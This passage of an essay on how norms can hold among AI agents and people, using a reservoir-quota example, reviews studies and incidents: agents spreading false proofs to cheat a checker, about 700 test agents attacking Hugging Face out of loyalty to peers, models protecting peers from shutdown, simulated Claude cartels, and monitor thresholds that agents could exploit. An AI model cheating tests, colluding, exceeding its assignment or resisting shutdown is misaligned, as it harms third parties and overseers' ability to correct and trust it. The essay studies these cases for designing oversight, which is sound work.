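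The channels that spread the cheating also exposed it, because the library was open to everyone and agents could find the false proofs there. For this reason, as The Indian Express reports, the DeepMind paper recommends monitored communication and graduated sanctions instead of cutting agents off from one another.

### Copies that make the same mistake

Copies of one model may also fail together without influencing one another. Suppose the agents on five farms each have a 2% chance of overdrawing by mistake in any season. If the mistakes are independent, all five will overdraw together about three times in a billion seasons. If the agents are copies that always make the same mistake in the same conditions, they will do so once in 50 seasons.

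Both groups average one violation every ten seasons, so tests of individual agents wouldn't distinguish them. But a reservoir that could easily survive one farm's mistake might not survive five at once.

Anderson thinks that AI developers underestimate this danger. Bad ideas may spread between agents, or many agents may encounter the same thing, such as a shared collection of code or a popular website, and be affected in the same way. This could happen even if the agents had not been hiding bad intentions. An agent's monitor should therefore run on a different model, since a copy of the agent might share its blind spots.

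The strength of these correlations is unclear. Anderson cites Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), who found that the spread of bad behaviour between agents is currently easy to prevent. The DeepMind agents also show that copies don't always respond to temptation the same way.

It can be hard to tell whether agents have copied one another. In *The Mechanics of a Swarm*, Lütje (2026) examined records from a public German wiki where agents from an OpenAI evaluation had shared answers without permission. The agents settled on common formats within a day. De Marzo and colleagues reproduced how the agents crowded onto particular pages with a model in which each agent copied what it could see.

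Lütje at first thought newcomers were learning a label that other agents used to coordinate. Among newcomers who adopted it, 40.2% had earlier requested other pages that contained it, compared with 31.7% of those who didn't adopt it. He later withdrew this interpretation, partly because copies of a model may come up with the same label independently. Which explanation is right matters in practice, because isolating agents would stop them from copying one another but wouldn't remove a tendency they already shared.

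### Loyalty to other agents

Agents can also be loyal to one another at the expense of everyone else. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents' hacking skills in environments it meant to be isolated. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, and around 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied the agents' messages and reasoning. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test would score them. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their assignment, but joined in because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers".

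Some agents even risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. The group also developed norms, including signals such as HOLD and VETO to stop agents from interfering with shared work. An agent that honoured these signals was trustworthy by the group's standards, but this did not help Hugging Face. Similarly, a farm would have reason to worry if its neighbours' agents had such a pact and kept it well.

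Anderson knew of no evidence that any agent had tried to report or stop the group, whereas 24% of the DeepMind agents opposed cheating. OpenAI's agents were unlikely to find the message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the group probably contained few agents that would object. This may explain the difference, since DeepMind gave all its agents an open message board from the start.

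Solidarity among agents can also work against their principals. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) found that models protected other models from shutdown.

Words like "loyalty" and "solidarity" refer here to what agents do for one another and needn't imply affection. Anderson reports that OpenAI thinks training contributed to the Hugging Face attack by teaching agents to take orders from other agents. If so, some of the apparent loyalty was obedience to the wrong party. He also describes a simulated business competition in which Claude agents formed illegal cartels. Anthropic blamed particular kinds of training, and the behaviour disappeared in a later model trained without them.

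Agents that talk about working together don't always do it. Lütje cites a study by Nakamura and colleagues (2026) in which agents planned in writing to collude but then didn't. His own analysis of the wiki found no reliable link between how much groups of agents coordinated and how much progress they recorded, although the records didn't show whether the agents' answers were right.

### How often does this happen?

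Someone who relies on individual tests could object that all of this evidence comes from case studies and artificial situations. Shen and colleagues designed their tasks to create conflicts between business and ethics. Their "deliberately narrow" claim is that realistic situations exist in which a model follows its developer's standards when working alone but not in a team. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, and in both of their software tasks no program could meet all the goals at once. DeepMind's agents had a faulty checker, competed for credit and faced no effective enforcement.

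Another reason the Hugging Face attack is an imperfect test of the inference is that the models may never have passed the individual tests the inference depends on. OpenAI had turned off monitoring and used models that were less likely than usual to refuse hacking requests. Anderson notes that it isn't clear how much alignment training they had received.

The reply is right that these cases don't show how common such failures are. The 700 attackers were a small minority of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched in those experiments, but they weren't a random sample, and an incident that reaches the news is unlikely to be typical. Wijk and colleagues didn't investigate whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. The Next Web says that the cheating in DeepMind's study recurred in independent runs. That makes a fluke less likely, but we can't infer from it how often agents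 working under different rules would cheat.

However, the inference is the stronger claim that agents that behave well alone will always behave well in a group. A few clear counterexamples are enough to refute it, even if they are rare. Individual tests can still be useful evidence, since an agent that breaks the quota when working alone is unlikely to be a safe member of a team.

Testing whole groups would help, but rare failures are easy to miss. Srinivasan and colleagues ran each arrangement about 30 times with each model. If a team broke a norm in 1% of runs, there would be about a 74% chance of seeing no violations in 30 runs. A district that relied on such a team for 1,000 separate decisions, each with the same risk, should expect about ten violations.

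## Can norms hold among agents whose values differ?

Teams of AI agents can break a norm even when they are all copies of one model, so similar values aren't enough to sustain a norm. Some theorists think similar values aren't necessary either, because people and machines can behave predictably towards one another if they have workable rules and somebody enforces them, however much they disagree about what is good.

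### Living together without agreeing

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) make this case for AI in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*. They reject what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the assumption that rational agents with enough time, information and freedom from bias would all agree on the same ethics. They argue that Eliezer Yudkowsky relies on this assumption when he proposes that an AI should pursue humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. If the axiom is true, moral disagreement is a mistake that better reasoning would remove.

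Leibo and colleagues doubt that education, information and time to think can settle every dispute. Fairness, for example, means equal shares in some cultures, but shares according to need, reward for effort or respect for rank in others. Yet courts, legislatures and habits of compromise can keep societies with deep disagreements peaceful. People also obey rules they dislike. A litigant may accept a ruling against her because she thinks the court had the right to decide. Others comply because the state would force them to, because they profit from the system, or out of habit. Leibo and colleagues conclude that social stability need not depend on shared values, and that trying to impose a single set of values risks coercion.

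They recommend that AI systems follow norms that vary with the setting. A mildly offensive joke might suit a comedy-writing assistant but not a technical support assistant. They want systems to know more about where and with whom they are working, and to keep adjusting to approval and disapproval. Communities would shape the norms of the systems they use. Authority would be spread among many overlapping bodies, so that no person or machine could gather enough power to ignore the others.

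The argument is convincing about the foundations of ethics, since people plainly can live together without agreeing on them. It is less convincing that people need no shared values at all, because existing societies do share some. Leibo and colleagues themselves say that peaceful disagreement often relies on widely held norms of procedure and on condemnation of extreme acts such as war crimes. Farmers at the reservoir could hold four different theories of fairness but might still need to agree that a district vote settles the quota.

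### Truce or consensus

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the philosopher John Rawls asked how citizens with incompatible religions and philosophies could maintain a just and stable society. His answer was an overlapping consensus, in which people accept the same political principles for different reasons. One citizen may support freedom of conscience because she thinks God does not value forced faith, and another because he values autonomy.

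Rawls contrasted this with a modus vivendi, a truce that each side keeps only while the balance of power makes it worthwhile. His example was Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century. Both thought a ruler should uphold the true religion and repress heresy, so whichever side became dominant would have ended toleration.

At the reservoir, too, a farmer who leaves his neighbour's share alone only so that he can keep borrowing her harvester is keeping a truce, which ends if he buys his own. In the inequality g ≤ p·s + v, the sanction s then falls to zero, and v, the weight he gives to the value behind the quota, was already zero. A farmer who wants the quota kept to protect next year's crop, for example, has a positive v even without the sanction. An overlapping consensus therefore depends on norm-value fit, though the farmers' reasons for wanting the quota can all differ.

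Rawls's account supports Leibo and colleagues only in part. They count coercion and self-interest among the sources of stability, but Rawls thought these would produce only a modus vivendi. He also expected citizens to share some political values, such as fair cooperation between free and equal people, though they could hold those values for different deeper reasons.

### Farmers who fine one another

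The best field evidence that people can enforce demanding norms on themselves comes from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she compared fisheries, pastures, forests and irrigation systems that had lasted for generations with others that had failed. She found eight design principles in the long-lasting ones:

- The resource and the group entitled to use it have clear boundaries.
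- Rules about use and upkeep fit each other and local conditions.
- Most of the people bound by the rules can take part in changing them.
- Monitors are users themselves or answer to the users.
- Sanctions are graduated, so they start small and grow with the seriousness and number of offences.
- Users have cheap, local ways to settle disputes.
- Outside authorities let users organise themselves.
- Large systems have several layers of organisation, with small groups inside bigger ones.

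None of these principles concerns what users should value. One of Ostrom's cases resembles the reservoir. Farmers at Castellón, in eastern Spain, shared irrigation canals, and records of their fines from 1443 survive. Ostrom estimated that they had about 25,000 opportunities to steal water that year. About 200 illegal waterings were recorded, a rate of 0.8%. The true rate must have been higher if some thieves escaped notice.

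People don't have to care about fairness to monitor others if they benefit from doing it. Where farmers take water in turns, monitoring takes very little effort, because the farmer who is next in line is already waiting at the canal and will lose water if the one before him takes too long. In the Swiss village of Törbel, the official who fined people for grazing too many cows kept half of each fine.

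Penalties for a first offense were often surprisingly small. Ostrom thought a small fine could be enough for someone who had broken a rule once in a difficult season, because it showed him that others had noticed. It also reassured everyone else that they weren't the only ones complying.

Cox, Arnold and Villamayor-Tomás (2010) reviewed 91 studies of such systems and found good support for Ostrom's principles. But her cases are much stronger evidence that people can manage without a state than that they can manage without shared values. She noted that her long-lasting communities were stable, and that their members shared a past, expected to share a future, and didn't differ greatly in wealth, ethnicity or other ways likely to divide them. A district of AI agents built by rival companies would have few of these advantages.

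### Who says what counts as a violation

People who punish one another also need to know which acts the others will punish. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the political scientist Barry Weingast (2012) argue in *What Is Law?* that a community doesn't need central enforcement if it has a common, public way of classifying acts as wrongful or not. Members use the classification to coordinate their punishments, even if each would have classified some acts differently.

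Suppose two neighbours rent machinery to a farm that is overdrawing. The farm needs machinery from only one of them, so it will stop overdrawing only if both refuse. Refusing costs each neighbour 1 in lost rent, and stopping the overdraw is worth 3 to each. If one neighbour thinks the other will refuse with probability q, refusing is worth 3q − 1 to her and renting is worth 0. She should refuse if q is at least one-third.

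If each neighbour has a private idea of what counts as overdrawing, one may doubt that the other objects to this case. A public ruling gives each a reason to expect the other to refuse, even if they still disagree about fairness and neither thinks the ruling was right.

*Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) describes a system like this in medieval Iceland. A "law speaker" could publicly label acts as unlawful, and juries of citizens declared offenders outlaws. Iceland had no public enforcers. Citizens had a duty to shun outlaws and could take their property, or even kill them, without being punished.

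A ruling can't make people punish if they have nothing to gain by it. If stopping the overdraw were worth only 0.5 to one of the neighbours, she would lose by refusing even if she were certain that the other would join her. Hadfield and Weingast's theory therefore requires the public classification to be close enough to each punisher's own view to make taking part worthwhile. The punishers don't have to agree on values, but some groups won't meet this condition.

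### What pointless rules are good for

Even with a clear public classification, members may not know whether others will act on it. In *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018) suggest that apparently pointless rules help people find out. They call a rule "silly" if following it has no direct material effect on anyone else, though the people who follow it may care about it deeply.

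The Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil, are one example. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows, keep them warm in smoke, and use only dark feathers. Over nine foraging trips they carried 402 arrows and used 9, because they shot most of their game with a shotgun. The others mock the one man who makes longer arrows with bright feathers.

In a model by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, each interaction has a possible victim and a bystander. Some group members always punish violations when they are bystanders, and the rest never do. If the rule is important, the victim gains 1 when the bystander is a punisher and loses 1 otherwise. Belonging to the group is therefore worthwhile only if more than half of its members are punishers. Members don't know the proportion, but they learn about it by watching bystanders.

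Interactions under silly rules let members watch more bystanders without risking that loss. This matters most when something has shaken their confidence. Suppose 60% of members are punishers and a newcomer's first guess is also 60%, but she is only as confident as if she had seen two people. In the simulation's settings, one bystander who fails to punish cuts her estimate to 40%. If she had started as confident as if she had seen 50 people, it would fall only to 59%.

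The simulations gave each group 100 members and then shook their confidence in this way. When silly rules governed nine out of ten interactions and were easy to uphold, about 75% of groups survived for a long period, with an average of 50 members. Groups with fewer silly rules either collapsed or lost most of their members before stabilising. When only 40% of members were actually punishers, groups with many silly rules broke up faster, which helped their members because they were better off leaving. But when the rules were hard to uphold and members were already confident, silly rules made groups more likely to collapse.

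The reservoir district might require every farm to paint its sluice gate blue by March. If neighbours complain about unpainted gates in spring, everyone has some evidence before summer that they will also complain about overdrawing. That evidence is only as reliable as the model's assumption that people who enforce one rule enforce them all. A farmer might complain about an unpainted gate but keep quiet when the district's richest landowner takes too much water.

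Köster and colleagues tested a related idea in agents that learned everything by trial and error. In the 2020 version of their study, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement and compliance behaviors*, eight agents at a time collected berries worth 4 points each. One of the 24 kinds of berry was poisonous. A hundred steps after an agent ate the poisonous kind, every further berry it collected was worth only 1 point. The harm came so late that agents left to themselves never learned to avoid the poison.

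In a second version, the other agents saw an agent change colour when it ate the poisonous berry, and they could punish it. The punished agent lost 35 points and the punisher gained 15. An agent lost 20 points if it punished one that hadn't changed colour. A third version added an identical taboo on a harmless berry.

Agents with both taboos were better at avoiding the poison throughout training. They eventually ate fewer forbidden berries in total, although twice as many kinds were forbidden. Some populations with only the useful taboo relapsed into punishing the innocent, but none with both taboos did. But the extra taboo raised the group's total score only in the middle of training, probably because punishments lowered it. Even a correct punishment lowered the group's score by 20 points overall, and a mistaken one lowered it by 55. Köster and colleagues think the taboo on the harmless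 berry helped by giving agents more practice at punishing, a skill they could use for any rule.

These agents cared only about their own points, so the experiment is good evidence that a group can learn to keep norms without shared values. But the experimenters chose what was taboo, made violations visible, and gave agents points for punishing violators. Agents stopped punishing fastest in the version with no taboos, where punishing earned no points.

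Current language models may struggle to work out a group's rules. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) had a newcomer join a group of agents that debated difficult questions. The others replied "No response." unless the newcomer followed a hidden rule, such as writing "brimble" instead of "because". Newcomers given only a memory of earlier debates mostly failed to learn the rule, even when they ran on a frontier model. Adding a component for inferring norms helped, but unevenly. Newcomers also copied the group's irrelevant habits, and kept doing so when it put them at a disadvantage.

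This is a problem for norms that agents must learn from silence and disapproval, but it isn't evidence that the agents need shared values. Agreeing about fairness wouldn't help anyone guess "brimble". Announcing the rules publicly, as Iceland's law speaker did, would help much more.

### Assurance and trust

The Japanese social psychologist Toshio Yamagishi would have said many of the arrangements above produce assurance rather than trust. Assurance is the expectation that someone will behave well because it is in their interest. Trust, in his sense, is the expectation that they will do so because of their character or their intentions towards us. He imagined a man with a machine in his throat that makes him swallow a thousand needles if he tells a lie. Anyone who knows about the machine can believe what he says without thinking he is honest.

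Agents can trust others to keep a norm because of their values or because of their incentives, but the second kind of trust, called assurance, lasts only as long as the incentives do. In an experiment that Yamagishi published in 1988, Japanese participants contributed less to a common pool than Americans did when nobody could punish free riders. When participants could be punished, the difference largely disappeared. Yamagishi argued that people in Japan relied more on stable groups whose members watched one another, and so had less reason to trust strangers when nobody was watching. However, the two groups may have differed in many other ways.

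*Undermining trust and cooperation* (Mulder and colleagues, 2006) reports an experiment in which some people played with a sanction that the experimenters later removed. These people then trusted the others less, and cooperated less, than people who had never had a sanction. Malhotra and Murnighan (2002) found something similar with binding contracts. People credited the contract for the other party's good behaviour, and their trust fell once they could no longer use one. Sanctions and binding contracts can therefore prevent people from learning whether they could have trusted one another without them.

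Assurance also takes continual work. In *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents*, Mark Burgess describes this using Promise Theory, which treats people and machines alike as agents that can make promises only about their own behaviour. Anyone who relies on another agent's promise must either check that it is keeping it or accept a risk. In simplified notation, the theory gives

checking rate = √(2(D − r)/m),

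where D is how far the other agent falls short of being fully trustworthy in the checker's opinion, r is the risk the checker will accept and m is a constant. The work of checking rises with the square of the rate. If D − r becomes four times as large, the agent checks twice as often and does four times as much work. If r is as large as D, it doesn't check at all.

Burgess reaches this formula through an analogy with kinetic energy, so its exact form may not describe real behaviour. The basic point that trust saves work doesn't depend on the formula. If each of 5 farms checks every other farm, that takes 20 checks. With 50 farms, it takes 2,450. People who trust one another can spend that time on something else. Machines might be able to do all the checking, and Burgess says there is no upper limit on the energy that artificial systems could choose to spend on watching their neighbours.

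### What enforcement can't supply

People who think norms need shared values can reply that enforcement depends on shared values too, because somebody has to want to enforce the rules. Self-interest is enough for the farmer waiting for his turn at the canal, and receiving half the fines gave the official at Törbel a good incentive. But an official who profits from fines also has a reason to invent offences, so someone has to check him, and someone may have to check that person too. Unless rivals check one another, the arrangement eventually relies on somebody who applies the rules fairly without supervision.

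People may enforce many everyday norms without relying on a principle. Heyes suggests in *Rethinking Norm Psychology* that people feel comfortable around familiar behaviour and uneasy around unfamiliar behaviour, and are friendly or unfriendly accordingly. These reactions could protect a norm with little effort, but they would protect unjust norms just as well as fair ones. AI agents might not react the same way.

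Enforcers also need some agreement about how to punish. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* calls informal rules about punishment "metanorms" and notes that they vary substantially between societies. One farmer might think a first overdraw deserves a warning, while another thinks it entitles him to break the offender's pump. The offender could see the broken pump as an attack and retaliate. It also helps if people know what a punishment is for. According to *Punish and Voice*, punishment increases cooperation when people combine it with signals about the norm.

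Rules also can't cover every case. Tomašev and colleagues quote Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which warns that rules can "fail to anticipate every situation" and turn out badly when followed rigidly. Suppose a barn catches fire and the only water nearby is in the reservoir. The quota has no exception for fires, but few of the farmers would want an agent to let the barn burn.

*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) suggests a way for norms to hold without shared values. An AI system can interpret a rule by asking what the people affected would agree to, so it could recognize that an "emergency vehicles only" sign may no longer apply once the emergency is over. An agent can work out what people would agree to without holding their values, but it must know what they care about. It must also want an answer they would accept, rather than the one that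 best suits its own principal.

Finally, no group catches every violation. A neighbour who looks at an intake once a day, at a random time, has only a 1 in 24 chance of catching a one-hour overdraw. Heavier fines can make up for this only until they reach the most the offender can pay. If overdrawing gains a farm 10 and the most it can pay is 60, a fine can't deter it unless the chance of detection is at least one in six. Below that level, the farm will comply only if it has some other reason to. When one of Google DeepMind's agents decided that the threat of punishment was a bluff, it started to cheat.

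Burgess goes further and says that people can enforce laws only if a majority already believes in them. This seems too strong if it applies to each community separately. Leibo and colleagues mention the desegregation of American schools, which the federal government enforced in places where many people hated it. But that enforcement came from outside those places and depended on officials and citizens who accepted the law or the authority of the courts.

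The replies therefore show only that enough agents must care whether others follow the rules, and that enough must accept the same procedures for interpreting and enforcing them. They can have different reasons for doing so, as in Rawls's overlapping consensus, and can rank values differently in the rest of their lives. The opposing side is right that norms can hold without general agreement on values, but it hasn't shown that they can hold for long if everyone follows the rules only to avoid punishment.

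### When each view is stronger

Relying on rules and enforcement makes the most sense when violations are easy to see. At Castellón, farmers could watch the water and had good reasons to. An agent's values matter much more when it can hide what it does, or when checking its work takes as much effort as doing it oneself.

Both enforcement and shared values are harder to rely on in large groups. The number of possible checks grows roughly with the square of the number of agents, and people who rarely meet have less reason to protect their reputations with one another. Members of a large group are also less likely to share values, or even to mean the same thing by fairness. Layers of organisation, as in Ostrom's eighth principle, are a more realistic solution than trying to make everyone agree. Shared values can help more in small groups whose members know one another well, though informal enforcement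 also works best in these groups.

When the stakes are high, enforcement tends to work better than shared values, as long as someone can still impose the penalty afterwards. A farmer who cares moderately about fairness may break the rules when a drought makes water ten times as valuable, but the district can raise its fines along with the price. Fines stop working if a single violation puts the violator beyond punishment, for instance by giving one company control of the dam. Leibo and colleagues would prevent this by spreading power widely beforehand. If one company gains control anyway, the others are protected only if it cares about them.

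Rules work well in familiar situations because people have had time to find the gaps and agree on how to fill them. In a new situation, agents have to judge what a rule is for, and a purely self-interested agent sharing a water supply, for example, will look for the interpretation that lets it take the most water. Shared values help here only if they include the value behind the rule and agents understand that value in similar ways.

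## How should a system of people and AI agents be designed?

Inspectors miss some violations, and people may act against shared values when they would gain a lot from a violation, so a mixed system needs both enforcement and values. The two also have to work together, because a farmer who thinks the quota is unjust will look for ways around it however good the meters are. Ajmeri and colleagues want designers to guide systems towards value-norm equilibrium, in which a group's norms match its members' values. They propose a research agenda, with no experiments and no formulas for the measures they recommend.

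### Keeping norms and values together

Ajmeri and colleagues treat each AI agent and its principal as a pair. The agent does the work, and the principal is accountable for what the pair does. They hold that a principal's accountability grows with her agent's autonomy. A farmer who leaves her agent to run the intake all summer is therefore more accountable than a farmer who approves every opening.

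An organisation, such as a water district, sets the norms. When norms and values conflict, the organisation can change the norms (Ajmeri and colleagues call this norm revision), or members can reconsider their values (value reflection). A farmer might decide to rank reserves above income, or discover a preference she hadn't noticed, since people sometimes learn what they value only when they have to act on it. Norms and values needn't match perfectly, and Ajmeri and colleagues think some disobedience may be good for a system.

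They list six kinds of mismatch, using examples about masks and vaccines that adapt easily to the reservoir.

| What conflicts | Example at the reservoir |
|---|---|
| A member's actions and her own values | A farmer who cares most about reserves draws her full share in a drought |
| A member's actions and the norm | A farm exceeds its quota |
| A member's values and the norm | The quota makes no allowance for a farmer's thirsty cattle |
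| A member's values and the group's values | One farmer wants large reserves in a district that prizes big harvests |
| The norm and the group's values | The district keeps a quota from wetter years after most farmers have come to want reserves |
| The norm and the group's behaviour | Most farms ignore the quota |

A district that only counted violations would miss the farmer who keeps to the quota while her cattle go thirsty. Ajmeri and colleagues therefore propose indices of misalignment for individual members, for groups and for changes over time. Suppose the farmers' average score for the quota falls from 0.3 to 0.1 to −0.1 over three seasons. The overall average is 0.1, the same as if the score had stayed at 0.1 each season, but only the falling score is a warning. Repeated violations, complaints and falling trust could contribute to such an index.

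Ajmeri and colleagues also expect two tipping points. At the first, changes in values force a group to revise a norm. For example, farmers might stop keeping the quota because they no longer believe it protects them from drought. At the second, a norm has a lasting effect on values. Farmers who have planned around a quota for years might come to care about the reserve itself. Ajmeri and colleagues say researchers can't yet predict either point, so a district might learn that support for its quota had collapsed only when farms were already ignoring it.

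### Learning values and choosing a quota

The district has to decide whose values count before it can learn them. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (Tzeng and Dignum, 2025) lists six candidates: direct users, those who decide to deploy a system, people it affects, the wider population, vulnerable groups and policymakers. Households with shallow wells below the reservoir might have no agent and no vote, but a bad quota could leave them without water. Excluding them makes agreement easier, but to their disadvantage.

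Some conflicts are easier to settle if certain values take priority. *Multi-level Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Zeng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) places universal human values above those of nations and industries, which in turn constrain those of organisations. Under this ranking, farmers couldn't vote to deprive the town of drinking water. But it wouldn't settle a dispute between a farmer who wants security and one who wants equal shares, and it leaves out the values of individuals. The district would still need a procedure, such as a vote, that the losers would accept.

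The district also has to choose how to learn people's values. Questionnaires are quick, but farmers can exaggerate their answers. Inferring values from choices takes longer and can attribute to someone a value she doesn't hold, as happened with the simulated drivers in Shanghai. Because people may not know their preferences until they face a decision, the district could also simulate a drought and have farmers practice responding to it. But they may choose differently when no real crop is at stake.

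In *Four Settings and a Proposal*, Noriega and Plaza divide the rest of the work into tasks. People who have agreed on a value decide what it means in practice and how to measure it, build ways to promote it into the system, and then assess the result. If the value is security, the farmers might agree that the town must have enough water at the end of summer. They could define this as at least 30 units in the reservoir on 1 October, and set a seasonal limit to achieve it.

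Noriega and Plaza would judge the limit by whether it achieves its aims, whether it is worth its cost compared with the alternatives, and whether each group finds it acceptable by its own values. Scoring norms by their consequences helps mainly with judging whether the limit achieves its aims. The combined quota from the earlier example did well on both security and equal shares, but it would give the large farm a third less water than the land rule would, so the farm's owner might still reject it.

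Noriega and Plaza recommend testing policies in a simulation first, to learn what the policies do and to help people agree. But the people who build the simulation can influence the result, for example by choosing how often dry seasons occur. Farmers should therefore be able to challenge the weather assumptions before they see which quota does best. Their paper sets out a position and doesn't test whether the process leads to better norms.

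### Deciding who answers for each agent

Sanctions have to reach a person or organisation that will respond to them. Noriega and Plaza distinguish delegated agency, in which an owner authorises an agent to act for her and is responsible for the effects, from undelegated agency, in which an agent does something consequential that nobody instructed it to do. If a farmer tells her agent to fill her tanks regardless of the quota, she is responsible for the overdraw, but if a faulty update makes the agent misread the gauge, the company that built or supplied the agent may be at fault.

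Neighbours can't investigate the software behind every overdraw. A workable rule would make the farmer pay first, then let her recover the money from the company if its software was at fault. Someone would then be accountable for every violation, and farmers would have a reason to choose their agents carefully. The rule would be hardest on small farms that can't afford to pursue a large company. Noriega and Plaza take their approach to liability from risk management and offer no experiment comparing different rules.

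They also suggest insurance or a contingency fund. If five agents are copies that could all make the same mistake in one season, and each mistake costs 20, the fund needs 100 available at once.

A principal that runs several agents, such as the utility, also needs someone to watch their combined draw. For this, it could use a safety lead together with a written safety document, the combination that worked best in Claude teams.

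Neighbours must also be able to tell whose agent opened an intake. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (Alqithami, 2025) proposes a shared log for this purpose in multi-agent systems (MAS). Each 40-byte entry contains the time, a code for the agent, its reward, and digital fingerprints of what it observed and did. If someone altered those data later, they would no longer match the fingerprints. Agents appear under pseudonyms, and a separate, protected list links these to real identities.

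Such a log needs little storage, about a gigabyte a year if each of 50 intakes adds one entry a minute. (Alqithami estimates 492 megabytes for 100 agents over a million steps, but the paper's formula gives about 6.6 gigabytes.) Privacy is a bigger concern, since the log may reveal when each farm irrigates.

The log can't stop an agent from making a false entry. If an agent pumps 25 units and records 20, the log will preserve the false figure, so the meter has to be outside the agent's control. Alqithami's simulations used an ordinary list of events, without the signatures and distributed storage in the design, so they didn't test the log's security.

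The system needs to track the reputation of the principal as well as the agent. Under the beta formula, an agent that has kept the quota in 2 seasons and broken it in 8 gets an estimate of 0.25. If its owner replaced it with a new agent that had no record, the estimate would rise to 0.5. The district could prevent this by keeping a record for each farmer and another for each version of the software. The software records would also help the district notice when violations on many farms had the same cause.

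### Monitoring and sanctions

Alqithami's adaptive accountability framework uses the log to detect harmful changes in a group's behaviour, work out which agents caused them and intervene.

A monitor can detect a change by adding up how far behaviour exceeds its normal level plus a small allowance. Suppose the farms together usually draw 100 units a day, the allowance is 5, and an alarm sounds when the running total passes 30. If they start drawing 112 units, the total rises by 7 a day and the alarm sounds on the fifth day. If they draw 104, it never sounds, so agents that know the allowance could take 4 extra units a day indefinitely.

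The framework then finds events that help predict later ones and joins them into chains. A chain with one link counts for 0.8, one with two links for 0.64, and so on. If one agent has a one-link chain to an overdraw and another has a two-link chain, they receive 56% and 44% of the responsibility. This can be unfair, because events that predict each other may have a common cause. Two farms that both pump on hot days could look linked even if neither influences the other.

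Like other systems of graduated sanctions, the framework starts with small penalties. If an agent keeps offending, the framework installs software that blocks its excessive actions. It can also restrict communication between agents suspected of colluding.

Alqithami tested the framework in two simulated games. In one game, agents repeatedly request shares of a limited resource, and taking close to the maximum counts as a violation. Across 324 combinations of settings in the two games, the framework reduced violations by a median of 11.9% compared with agents trained by a standard method. The table shows violation rates for one set of conditions in the resource game, with no deliberate saboteurs.

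| Agents | Standard training | Full framework | Penalties only | Blocking only | Hard limit on every agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52% | 41% | 52% | 41% | 0% |
| 50 | 75% | 63% | 75% | 63% | 0% |
| 100 | 71% | 63% | 71% | 63% | 0% |

In this game, local penalties made almost no difference unless the framework also blocked actions, although Alqithami concludes that local penalties are sufficient. The penalties may have been too small compared with what agents gained, or the agents may have responded too slowly. The framework also achieved nothing unless it worked out who was responsible. When a tenth of the agents were saboteurs, it ranked the right agent as most responsible in 97% of the cases where it produced a ranking.

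The framework improved on standard training by only 1.5% in a group of 500 agents without saboteurs. With 50 agents, it made shares slightly less equal. Many farmers would also refuse to let a district install software in their agents.

The hard limit prevented every violation and produced the highest total reward, about 11% more than the full framework with 100 agents. This suggests that the district should probably fit a valve wherever one can close an intake at the quota. Farmers would then need norm trust only for what the valve can't control, such as a private well that drains the same water. But a valve would also stop an agent from taking water to put out a fire.

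### Admitting newcomers

A newcomer has no track record, and its agent may know the written quota but not customs such as warning downstream neighbours before pumping heavily. Agents struggle to learn customs from silence and disapproval, as the debate experiments with "brimble" showed. The district could instead train newcomers' agents on records of how existing farms behave.

*HAVA* (Hybrid Approach to Value Alignment; Varys, Cerutti and colleagues, 2025) combines written rules with customs learned from data. If the agent chooses an action that the written rules forbid, the system carries out the closest permitted one instead. The agent can break customs, but this lowers what the paper calls its reputation, a number between 0 and 1. Only the training process uses this number, so it isn't a reputation among other agents.

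The system multiplies the agent's gains by its reputation and increases its losses. With a reputation of 0.5, a reward of 10 becomes 5 and a loss of 10 becomes 15. When the agent complies, its reputation recovers slowly at first, and the designer chooses how many compliant steps a full recovery takes.

The time an agent takes to regain its reputation determines whether it gains by breaking a custom. In a simple test, an agent could reach a goal by going round a lawn or by breaking custom and crossing it. Going round was always worth 67. The quickest route across the lawn was worth 86 if a full recovery took four steps, but only 15 if it took five, because the agent then reached the goal before it had regained its reputation. A route that crossed less of the lawn was then the best choice, until recovery took nine steps.

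In a second test, an agent learned to drive across a busy junction. Varys and colleagues compared it with versions that had only the written rules or only the learned customs.

| Driver | Time to cross | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated human drivers | 217–225 steps | Stop for traffic with priority |
| Rules and customs | About 225 steps | Much like the human drivers |
| Written rules only | About 150 steps | Safe, but accelerates abruptly |
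| Learned customs only | About 160 steps | Accelerates normally, but doesn't stop at the junction |

The combined version matched the human drivers only when a full recovery took 45 steps. With a recovery of 4 or 15 steps, it crossed in about 200 steps. The "human" drivers were also simulated, and only one agent was learning, so the test doesn't show what would happen if every driver were adapting to the others. HAVA can also learn bad customs if they are legal. If established farms always pump hardest on the night before the town needs water, a newcomer's agent will learn to do the same.

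Unlike training, a deposit can protect the neighbours from a newcomer who plans to cheat. Suppose a farmer who doesn't care about the quota would gain 10 by overdrawing, and the district detects overdrawing one time in five. She will comply if she stands to lose at least 50. The district could return the deposit gradually as she builds a record of compliance. A deposit that large might keep out honest farmers with little money, so better meters could be fairer. If they doubled the chance of detection, the district could halve the deposit.

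### Breaking the quota for a good reason

HAVA never allows an agent to break a written rule, an approach that suits rules against crashing cars better than it suits a water quota. Ajmeri and colleagues think an agent may depart from a norm if it can justify doing so. If the barn is on fire, the agent could exceed the quota, report it immediately and let the district decide afterwards whether the reason was good enough.

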